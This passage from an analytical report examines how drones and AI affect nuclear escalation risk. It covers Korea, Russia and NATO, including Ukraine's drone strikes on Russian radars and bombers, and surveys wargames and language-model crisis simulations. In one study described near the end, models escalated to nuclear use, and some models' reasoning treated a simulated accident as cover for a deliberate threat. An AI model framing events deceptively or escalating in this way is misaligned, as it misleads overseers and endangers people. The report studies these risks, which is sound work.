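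For Kim, by contrast, striking first does little to reduce his loss (F, as defined earlier), because he cannot reach most of the American weapons that would destroy him. That should make him wait. He has a reason to fire early only if he thinks the war for his survival has already begun and hopes that a nuclear strike on a port or an airfield would shock the allies into stopping.

If Kim trusts his officers to retaliate after his death, he can wait out an ambiguous alarm instead of firing for fear of losing the chance. But giving more officers that authority also means that more of them could mistake a dead telephone line for a sign that he has been killed.

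The record so far does not clearly favour either side of the argument. The South has talked about Kill Chain for more than a decade, and the North has never fired a nuclear weapon at it. But the North has built more mobile missiles and laid down rules for striking after its leader's death. Kim cited Kill Chain as evidence of a worsening situation when he presented the 2022 law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. Southern precision weapons have probably made a deliberate Northern attack less attractive but an error during a conventional war more dangerous. AI that speeds up the search for launchers would strengthen both effects.

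### A suspended agreement and an unanswered telephone

In September 2018 the two Koreas signed a military agreement that created buffer zones at sea and along the land border. It barred drones within 15 km of the demilitarised zone in the east and 10 km in the west. The agreement was still in force in 2022, but it did not stop the North from flying drones to Seoul that year.

Yoon's government suspended part of the inter-Korean military agreement in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, and the North said it would restore all the military measures it had halted. The South suspended the rest in June 2024 over the North's rubbish balloons. RIA Novosti's *Южная Корея восстановит в действии межкорейское военное соглашание* (2026) reports that Lee promised in January 2026 to restore the agreement. The next month, his government said it would seek to reinstate the no-fly zone,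 but by June that was still only a proposal. A no-fly zone would mean fewer stray drones, but the South would also see less of the artillery aimed at Seoul, which was one of Yoon's reasons for suspending the zone.

The border has since come into dispute. The North's new constitution treats South Korea as a foreign country but does not define the border between them (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). In September 2026, mine blasts inside the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean soldiers. Seoul blamed a North Korean mine, and Pyongyang denied it. On 23 October, the South renewed its offer of military talks on the border line's location (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*).

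A retired general who once negotiated with the North said in November that the two sides no longer share an agreed line (Park, 2026, *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*). Experts said that settling the line would take concessions neither side is likely to make (Hwang, 2026, *MDL issue requires concessions unlikely from either side*). Until they make them, a drone a few hundred metres inside the zone could be across the line on one army's map but not on the other's.

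The North stopped answering the South's daily calls in April 2023. Seoul made its October 2026 offer of talks in a public statement, which suggests that the North is still not answering. The remaining line is a telephone at the border village of Panmunjom that links the North Korean army with the UN Command, and the North uses it when it wants to. On 9 October 2024, the date of one of the flights over Pyongyang, its army called the American side to explain construction near the border, so that nobody would mistake the work for something more threatening.

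The South can send messages through the same telephone. In July 2025 it used the UN Command to tell the North when it would return six people whose boats had drifted south. The North did not reply, but its vessels were waiting at the handover point. The return could go ahead without a reply, but after a drone flight over Pyongyang, Seoul would need to know within minutes whether the North believed its explanation.

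## Russia and NATO: drones against nuclear forces during the war in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has used drones to damage a radar that would warn Russia of an American nuclear attack and to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. No other nuclear-armed state has lost parts of its strategic forces to drones, so this war is the best evidence of how a government behaves when that happens.

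Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and does not belong to NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states that supplies many of Ukraine's arms. But Russian officials often describe the war as a fight against NATO, and three NATO members (the United States, Britain and France) have nuclear weapons. After each Ukrainian strike, Russia had to consider whether one of these three countries was behind it.

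### Two large arsenals on high alert

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its stockpile. Nearly 1,800 of these are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases, about as many as the United States has deployed. A similar number are for shorter-range weapons.

Russia and the United States both keep long-range missiles ready to launch on warning. Analysts think Russia stores the warheads for its shorter-range weapons in central depots. President Vladimir Putin said in December 2024 that these shorter-range forces should also be on "constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that crews have fitted the warheads. A missile fired from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, would take about four minutes to reach Warsaw, according to the formula used for India and Pakistan.

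Under Russia's doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues report that in practice either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must co-sign the order, though Putin appoints both.

Neither Russia nor NATO's nuclear members rule out using nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War, NATO planned to do so if it could not stop the larger Soviet army. Russia now has the weaker conventional forces, so it is the side more tempted to use nuclear weapons first.

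Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each chooses what help to send. A clash over Estonia could therefore involve four nuclear-armed governments, including Russia's. France may also extend its nuclear protection. President Emmanuel Macron announced early in 2026 that France could send nuclear weapons to other European countries, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). Russia has a treaty ally in Belarus, where a nuclear storage site is nearly complete, and North Korean troops have fought for Russia. Article 5 does not cover Ukraine, so NATO members could arm it without having to fight for it.

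Neither side could disarm the other. Besides its roughly 60 bombers, Russia has 13 missile submarines and many missiles on trucks and in silos. NATO has American, British and French submarines at sea.

### The end of New START and the channels that remain

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required them to exchange data. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant found no remaining treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for a year, but Washington did not want to restrict itself while China's arsenal grew.

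The lapse will change the size of the forces slowly. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. It could arm its bombers within days, but reloading submarines would take months and changing the land-based missiles would take several years. The loss of data may matter sooner, because in a crisis a government that knows less about its rival's routine will find it harder to tell whether an unusual movement is preparation for war.

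Some older arrangements survive, including a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war and another that requires notice of long-range missile launches. Russia used the notification channel in November 2024 to warn Washington about half an hour before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, so American officers knew to expect the launch.

The American and Russian defence ministries can also talk to each other. In March 2023, according to the Pentagon, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The American defence secretary and his Russian counterpart spoke by telephone the next day. NATO itself has had much less contact with Moscow since it suspended practical cooperation in 2014. At a summit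 in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар“* (2026).

### Drones in Russia's 2024 doctrine

Putin announced wider conditions for nuclear use on 25 September 2024. He signed the new doctrine on 19 November, two days after President Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia (Asia-Plus, 2024).

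The Russian Foreign Ministry's English text of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross Russia's border. These include aircraft, cruise missiles and "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles". In the 2020 version, only a ballistic missile launch met this condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*.

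Two other conditions could apply to drone attacks. Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. That infrastructure could include a warning radar, and this condition predates 2024. Russia may also use them if conventional aggression creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The equivalent condition in 2020 was a threat to "the very existence of the state", which is much harder to meet. A separate paragraph treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which obviously refers to Ukraine and the United States.

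The doctrine gives no number for "massive". Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones over the border on many nights, so on a literal reading it has repeatedly met the condition. But the conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it, and the doctrine lists uncertainty about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use among the principles of deterrence. It is also unclear whether Russian territory includes the parts of Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed. If it does, almost any Ukrainian advance threatens Russia's territorial integrity.

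*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, interpreted the revised doctrine as intimidation aimed at NATO and saw no increased danger of nuclear use in Ukraine. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether Russia's military has changed its plans.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, stretched the doctrine further on 23 November 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *Dmitry Medvedev Allows for a Preventive Nuclear Strike*, he wrote that a mass attack with non-nuclear weapons could justify a preventive nuclear strike if the attack could cause a technological, environmental or social disaster. The doctrine lists such disasters among the risks that Russia hopes to deter, but not among the five conditions for nuclear use.

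### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

On 22 May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at Armavir in southern Russia, where two large radars detect ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of them. A few days later drones attacked a similar radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire there but no damage to the radar.

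A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars had been watching Ukrainian forces in the south. Geometry limits how far that could be true. Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. To be visible at a distance d, an object has to be higher than about

h = d²/(2R),

where R is about 8,500 km, the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly. Crimea is roughly 500 km from Armavir, which gives a minimum height of about 15 km. An ATACMS missile climbs above that, but drones and nearly all aircraft stay below it. At 1,500 km the minimum is about 130 km, higher than any missile Ukraine was then firing.

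Acton (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*. The Armavir radar could probably detect some ATACMS missiles aimed at Crimea, but these were getting through anyway. Attacking Orsk brought no direct military benefit.

The strikes were dangerous because Russia's nuclear forces use the radars to check satellite reports of a launch. Suppose officers think there is a 1% chance that a satellite alarm is a real attack, and a radar would detect a real attack 95% of the time. If the radar sees nothing, the chance falls to about 0.05%. If the radar is broken, the chance stays at 1%, and the officers have lost their best means of dismissing the alarm. Russia has other radars, so Acton thought the strikes had not weakened the system much. He was more concerned that Russia might expect further strikes, or believe that Washington had ordered these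 strikes to prepare for a nuclear war.

Russia said little about the attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known about or even directed them. On 3 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response". The United States officially told Ukraine that it was concerned. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, later told Meduza (2025) that the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine that it should be careful with certain targets.

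### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers at their air bases. Its security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months smuggling small drones into Russia and hiding them in wooden cabins on trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the trucks to within 5–10 km of the bases, according to NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry. This put the bases in range of the drones, which can fly little more than ten kilometres. The SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, and the trailers self-destructed. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds that the operators sent their commands over Russia's mobile phone network. One truck bound for Ukrainka air base, near China, reportedly caught fire before it arrived.

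Operators steered the drones by watching video from them. The autopilot was ArduPilot, free software popular with hobbyists, which could keep a drone on course when its operator briefly lost the signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Following a stored route does not require AI. Chatham House also cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find the bombers' weak spots. The SBU said that AI took over when drones lost their signal, but nobody outside Ukraine has shown how many hits depended on it. The trucks mattered more than the software because they carried short-range drones past thousands of kilometres of air defences.

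Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* found independent confirmation of 22 hits. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web* (2025) reports that satellite images show 13 aircraft destroyed, including a transport aircraft and several Tu-22M3 bombers, which have a shorter range than Russia's heavy bombers. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 heavy bombers destroyed and an eighth reportedly damaged.

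Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack Russia's bombers, because they had been firing cruise missiles at its cities. But Russia does not divide its bombers into nuclear and conventional fleets, so Ukraine could not destroy the bombers without also destroying part of Russia's nuclear forces. The United States, by contrast, has made some of its bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons and marked the difference on its B-52s with small fins that an inspector can see.

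Russia's public response was muted. Putin reportedly told Trump that he would have to respond, but the missile and drone attacks that followed looked routine at first, according to EurAsian Times. Russia was already bombing Ukraine so heavily that more conventional strikes could do little to signal special anger. On the night before the operation, it had launched 472 drones, a record at the time.

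Russia has moved most of its bombers to Ukrainka, an airfield about 6,000 km from Ukraine. Satellite images showed 39 Tu-95s and 11 Tu-160s there on 11 September 2026, according to Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026). The distance protects them from most Ukrainian drones, but keeping so many on one airfield would make it easier for a nuclear-armed enemy to destroy them.

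Ukraine has kept attacking the aircraft that remain further west. Drones wrecked a Tu-95, a bomber Russia last built in 1992, at Engels air base in July 2026 and at least one more in late August. Kristensen and colleagues think about 200 bomber warheads could be stored at Engels and Ukrainka, though Russia may have reduced the share at Engels. As at the Kirana Hills, a conventional drone aimed at Engels could land near a nuclear store.

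In November 2026 Ukraine struck Savasleyka, an air base with MiG-31 aircraft armed with the Kinzhal, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Ukraine said it had hit three of the aircraft but did not name the weapon it used, according to *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026).

### Drones and missiles over NATO territory

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Allied jets shot down up to four, the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. Russia denied that it had sent them deliberately. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, had warned Poland that drones were approaching, and Poland's top general called the warning surprising but useful.

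Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which does not commit members to fight. Until that year members had invoked Article 4 only seven times, according to The Baltic Times' *The Economist*. Estonia also asked for consultations after three Russian fighters flew through its airspace on 19 September. The Russian pilots rocked their wings in response to the jets that intercepted them, but did not use the radio or change course.

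Vesti.bg's *Руски дронове над НАТО* (2026) reported that Frederic Lemieux of Georgetown University had counted 25 violations attributed to Russia in 2026 by 20 November, compared with 18 in 2025 and six in 2024. On 29 May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galati and slightly injured a woman and a child. They were the first civilians hurt on NATO soil in such an incursion, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila* (2026).

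The rise looks like growing Russian boldness, but 20 of the 25 cases were in Romania, across the Danube from Ukrainian ports that Russia bombs. Romania's defence ministry has counted both the incursions and the attacks near its border:

| | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Russian attacks near the border | 28 | 123 |
| Drone incursions into Romania | 9 | 39 |
| Incursions per 100 attacks | 32 | 32 |

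The number of incursions rose with the number of attacks, as one would expect if most of the drones had strayed. This correlation does not show that the flights into Poland were also accidental. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) gives a higher count of incursions, more than 40 in the first half of the year.

Many of the drones that enter the Baltic states are Ukrainian, diverted by Russian jamming on their way to Russian ports and refineries. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 15 incidents there by late May, more than the nine in all of 2025. On 19 May 2026, a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. Because jamming can change a drone's course, its flight path is poor evidence of who launched it. If a drone had killed people in Riga, the Latvian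 government might have blamed Russia for a Ukrainian drone, though Russia would have been partly responsible because of its jamming.

Poland faced a harder case on 20 November 2026, when three Russian cruise missiles landed there. Polish prosecutors identified them as Kh-101s, which have a nuclear version, the Kh-102. As with China's DF-26, radar could not show which version was coming. Poland and its allies had good reason to assume the conventional one, because Russia had been firing Kh-101s at Ukraine for years and was doing so that night. Without an attack on Ukraine to explain them, the missiles would have been far more alarming.

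Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident a provocation, while Trump said Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles, by mistake". Ion (2026) reports in *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* that on the night of 23–24 November Polish forces had permission to shoot down a Russian drone but let it turn back, partly because the wreckage could have hurt people on the ground.

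Drones have also appeared near nuclear forces in NATO countries. In December 2025, five unidentified drones flew over Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines. They did no reported damage, but the flight showed that someone could get drones over a base on which France's ability to retaliate depends.

### Poseidon

Russia is also building an unmanned nuclear weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. Russia began underwater trials in 2018 and tested it again in October 2025, but in March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational. The submarine *Belgorod* can reportedly carry six, and Russia launched a second carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, in November 2025.

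Poseidon would have to steer itself, because its operators could not reach it by radio deep underwater. Even at 130 km/h, a speed often attributed to it, travelling 7,000 km would take more than two days. That is far too slow for a surprise attack on missiles or bombers, so it makes most sense as a weapon of retaliation that missile defences cannot stop. A human would still order the launch, but might be unable to call the weapon back if the war ended a day later.

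### Why Russia held back

A drone strike on a warning radar is most dangerous when the attacker can follow it with nuclear missiles. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, which made its attacks less frightening. Russian officials suspected the involvement of the United States, which did have them, but American forces were not dispersing for war, and Washington publicly distanced itself from strikes inside Russia.

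Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow a drone attack with a nuclear one. Most other rivalries lack that reassurance, since India, Pakistan, China and the United States could all do so. South Korea is closest to Ukraine's position, but American troops are stationed there and would fight beside it from the first day. Ukraine also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons if Russia used one, so something else must have held Russia back, perhaps the likely reaction of the United States, China and India.

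Russia's losses also barely reduced its ability to retaliate. The seven Tu-95s destroyed in June 2025 were about 1% of its roughly 580 long-range missiles and bombers. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber and every warhead at the bomber bases, nearly 1,600 deployed warheads would have remained on missiles. In the terms used earlier, F/S hardly changed, so Russia had no reason to use its weapons before it lost them. The Atlantic Council similarly thinks nuclear use is unlikely after attacks of this size, but possible if a state were losing a large part of its arsenal.

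Such losses would weaken a smaller arsenal more. Seven launchers would be 12% of a force of 60, the number used earlier to illustrate North Korea's. The owner would also have to wonder whether the attacker had found the other 53. Even Russia might react differently if drones began to hit submarines in port or mobile missile launchers. It has reportedly built a drone control centre with anti-drone nets at its submarine base in Kamchatka, a sign that it takes that possibility seriously.

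A third explanation is that Russia never intended to carry out the threats in its doctrine, at least for attacks like these, and made them to frighten NATO. This fits well with Medvedev's article, which said that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike, but that there had been no "direct necessity" for one. According to Vlasti.net's *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War judged that the Kremlin wanted Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes. The threats failed to stop Ukraine, but they had some effect on Western governments, whose fear of escalation helped delay permission to use American missiles inside Russia until November 2024.

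Other nuclear threats may not be bluffs. Pakistan and North Korea have much weaker conventional forces than their opponents and might have few other ways to avoid defeat, whereas Russia could absorb the loss of some bombers while its army kept advancing. American officials worried most about Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, when Russia's army was retreating in southern Ukraine. This suggests that defeat on the battlefield is more likely to trigger nuclear use than damage to an air base.

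The record is also too short to rule out even a very high risk of nuclear use. Six of the main attacks were two on the radars, Spider's Web, and those on Engels in December 2022, July 2026 and August 2026. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance that none would lead to it would still have been 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

All three explanations were true at once, so it is impossible to tell from the war which mattered most, or whether Russia would have held back if one had been missing. Russia's restraint may also have made its next threat harder to believe. Acton suggested in 2024 that Russia might respond to further attacks on its warning and command systems by raising the alert level of its nuclear forces. A leader whose written warnings no longer worked would have more reason to try that, and NATO would then have to decide whether the alert was another warning or preparation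 for a nuclear strike.

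## Experiments with drones and AI advisers in simulated crises

Nuclear crises are rare and governments keep much about them secret, so researchers cannot directly measure how drones or AI change the risk of escalation. Instead, they have run simulated crises, at first with people and more recently with large language models, the software behind chatbots. In a simulation, researchers can change one detail, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and keep everything else the same, but they cannot learn how likely a war is.

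### A lost drone and a lost crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet had a crew and the drone did not, but Russia may also have reacted more strongly because this was its second loss in a month.

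To isolate the effect of having a crew aboard, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven short games for *Wargame of Drones* with 28 players who had military experience. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on advice for a senior commander.

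All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. If losing a crew made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the probability that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Seven teams are a tiny sample, but chance is not a very good explanation for the result.

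The players' discussions suggest some reasons. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", while those who had lost a crew spoke more angrily. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Still, both groups talked mostly about preventing the next attack, and the drone teams worried about looking weak more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One drone team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threaten retaliation if Katunia fired again. This was a restrained response to the first loss, but it would have exposed American pilots to any further attack.

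Money doesn't seem to explain the difference. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never discussed its price. Price didn't decide the American response in 2019 either, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

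Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. The scenarios involved the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived. So the deaths alone do not explain the results of the games.

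The experiments cover only the case of a powerful country losing one unarmed drone over friendly territory. The games had no opposing team, so they could not show how Katunia would respond. Lin-Greenberg expects countries to lose patience after repeated losses, and sooner if they have few drones. The experiments also did not test how people react when a rival's drones attack them. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have escalated in May 2025 over the loss of its own drones, but India, by its own account, escalated in response to Pakistani drone attacks.

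Who took part also matters when applying these results to the Asian pairs. The survey sampled only American officers, and Lin-Greenberg suggests repeating the games with players from other countries. A few experiments have used real countries as the rivals instead of invented ones. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes 2019 exercises about crises with China and North Korea, one of which began with a North Korean position on a ridge 20 km inside South Korea. But the sessions took place at American institutions, including a naval base and the National Defense University, and the players worked under guidance from an American president. The American results may not carry over to a Pakistani officer who loses a drone to India and faces a stronger neighbour and a public that may treat the loss as a humiliation.

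### Less anger, more flights

Losing a drone may anger people less than losing a crewed aircraft, but drones may still lead to more confrontations, because the absence of a pilot affects whether a government sends the aircraft, whether its rival shoots it down, and how the first government responds. Lin-Greenberg's main experiment tested only the last of these decisions.

Having no pilot aboard also makes the earlier decisions easier. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, shares the concern about low-risk first moves described earlier. The rival may also be more willing to fire. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones lead states to use force more often but help limit escalation once a crisis has begun.

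The rival's decision adds a factor to the earlier calculation of how drones change the total risk. The expected number of escalations is now the number of flights, times the chance that the rival shoots one down, times the chance that a loss leads to strikes. In an invented example, ten crewed flights each have a 1% chance of being shot down, and each loss has a 50% chance of leading to strikes, which gives 0.05 expected escalations. If 100 drone flights each have a 5% chance of being shot down, and each loss has only a 2% chance of leading to strikes, the total is 0.1. That is twice as many escalations, even though each loss is 25 times less likely to cause strikes. With 20 drone flights the total would be only 0.02, and drones would have made the crisis safer.

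### Autonomous forces on both sides

A game in which both sides have players can show how one reaction leads to the next. RAND ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. Everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the work, said the question was whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

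According to an account of the game from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this mattered little because the carrier was old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

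China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died up to that point. Japan and the United States decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a missile attack on both fleets, which withdrew after taking damage and casualties. When the game ended, the Americans said they would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

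The game's outcome is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results. The Chinese players may have considered attacks on unmanned targets low-risk, and their opponents held back for a while. But as their losses added up, the opponents eventually attacked a crewed Chinese submarine, killing people aboard. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting at the front. The most dangerous combination is machines making the decisions while people are exposed to attack, which was roughly China's position.

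RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding stands out more than speed. The blockade baffled the Americans because they did not know what the AI was trying to achieve. The largest steps, sinking the submarine and firing the missiles, look like deliberate choices. People presumably also had to invent the AI's advice. One game like this is useful for finding ways a war might go wrong, but not for estimating how often they would happen.

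To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons. Similarly, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found in survey experiments that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). A government that hands a decision to a machine may therefore deter its rival better, but it would be less able to stop if the machine is wrong.

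Experts have since played through a crisis in the South China Sea involving the Philippines, set in about 2030, when both the United States and China had large fleets of unmanned submarines, boats and aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024), which reported on the game, pointed out that remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive, even when the link is working. An operator may therefore be calmer than a pilot but know less about what has just happened.

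### Early tests of language models, and a cheap remedy

Wargames with human players are expensive to organize, while a language model can play one hundreds of times. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models that their makers have long since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The most extreme was GPT-4-Base, the only one without the usual training to give answers that people rate highly.

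Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how easily a user could reduce this tendency. They repeated the neutral version of the game, which starts without an invasion or a cyberattack, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They changed the instructions or the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and ran each version ten times.

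| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| About 50 words of advice on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model chose about six nuclear actions in total across its ten runs, and with the de-escalation instruction it chose none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

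Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows that a user can reduce escalation in this game with almost no effort. A user could very probably increase it too. Lowering the temperature mostly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. The scoring is also crude, since thirty peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear strike. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model could therefore score very well by giving up every disputed island, which is advice no defence ministry would want.

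### Nuclear games with and without a deadline

Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which newer models took the parts of two rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The three models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two states were invented but loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so the results cannot be broken down by real pairs of countries. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

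The models saw 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Alerts and other nuclear signals began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the scale. Payne counts all of these as games with tactical nuclear use, but the scale places a threat of strategic attack above the use of smaller weapons. Claude explained one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The count may therefore include a game or two in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, though the models did use them often. The models never chose the eight options involving a concession, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

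Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 more than the other models. In open-ended games, it reached 450 on the escalation scale in one of six appearances and never won. In games with a fixed final turn, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900. The open-ended games alone would have made it look cautious. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

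The simulation also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being raised one to three steps above what the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. In some games a model's written reasoning described its own accident as useful cover for a deliberate threat. The games allowed public statements but had no private hotline, so they provide little evidence on whether a call like the one India failed to make in 2022 would have helped.

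The main weakness of these games is that the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a cautious player still lost ground whenever its opponent escalated further. One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. GPT-5.2's losing streak in the open-ended games therefore shows that restraint loses under rules partly designed to penalise it. Nobody has reported how experienced officials would play the same game, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models.

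### The same questions for nine nuclear states

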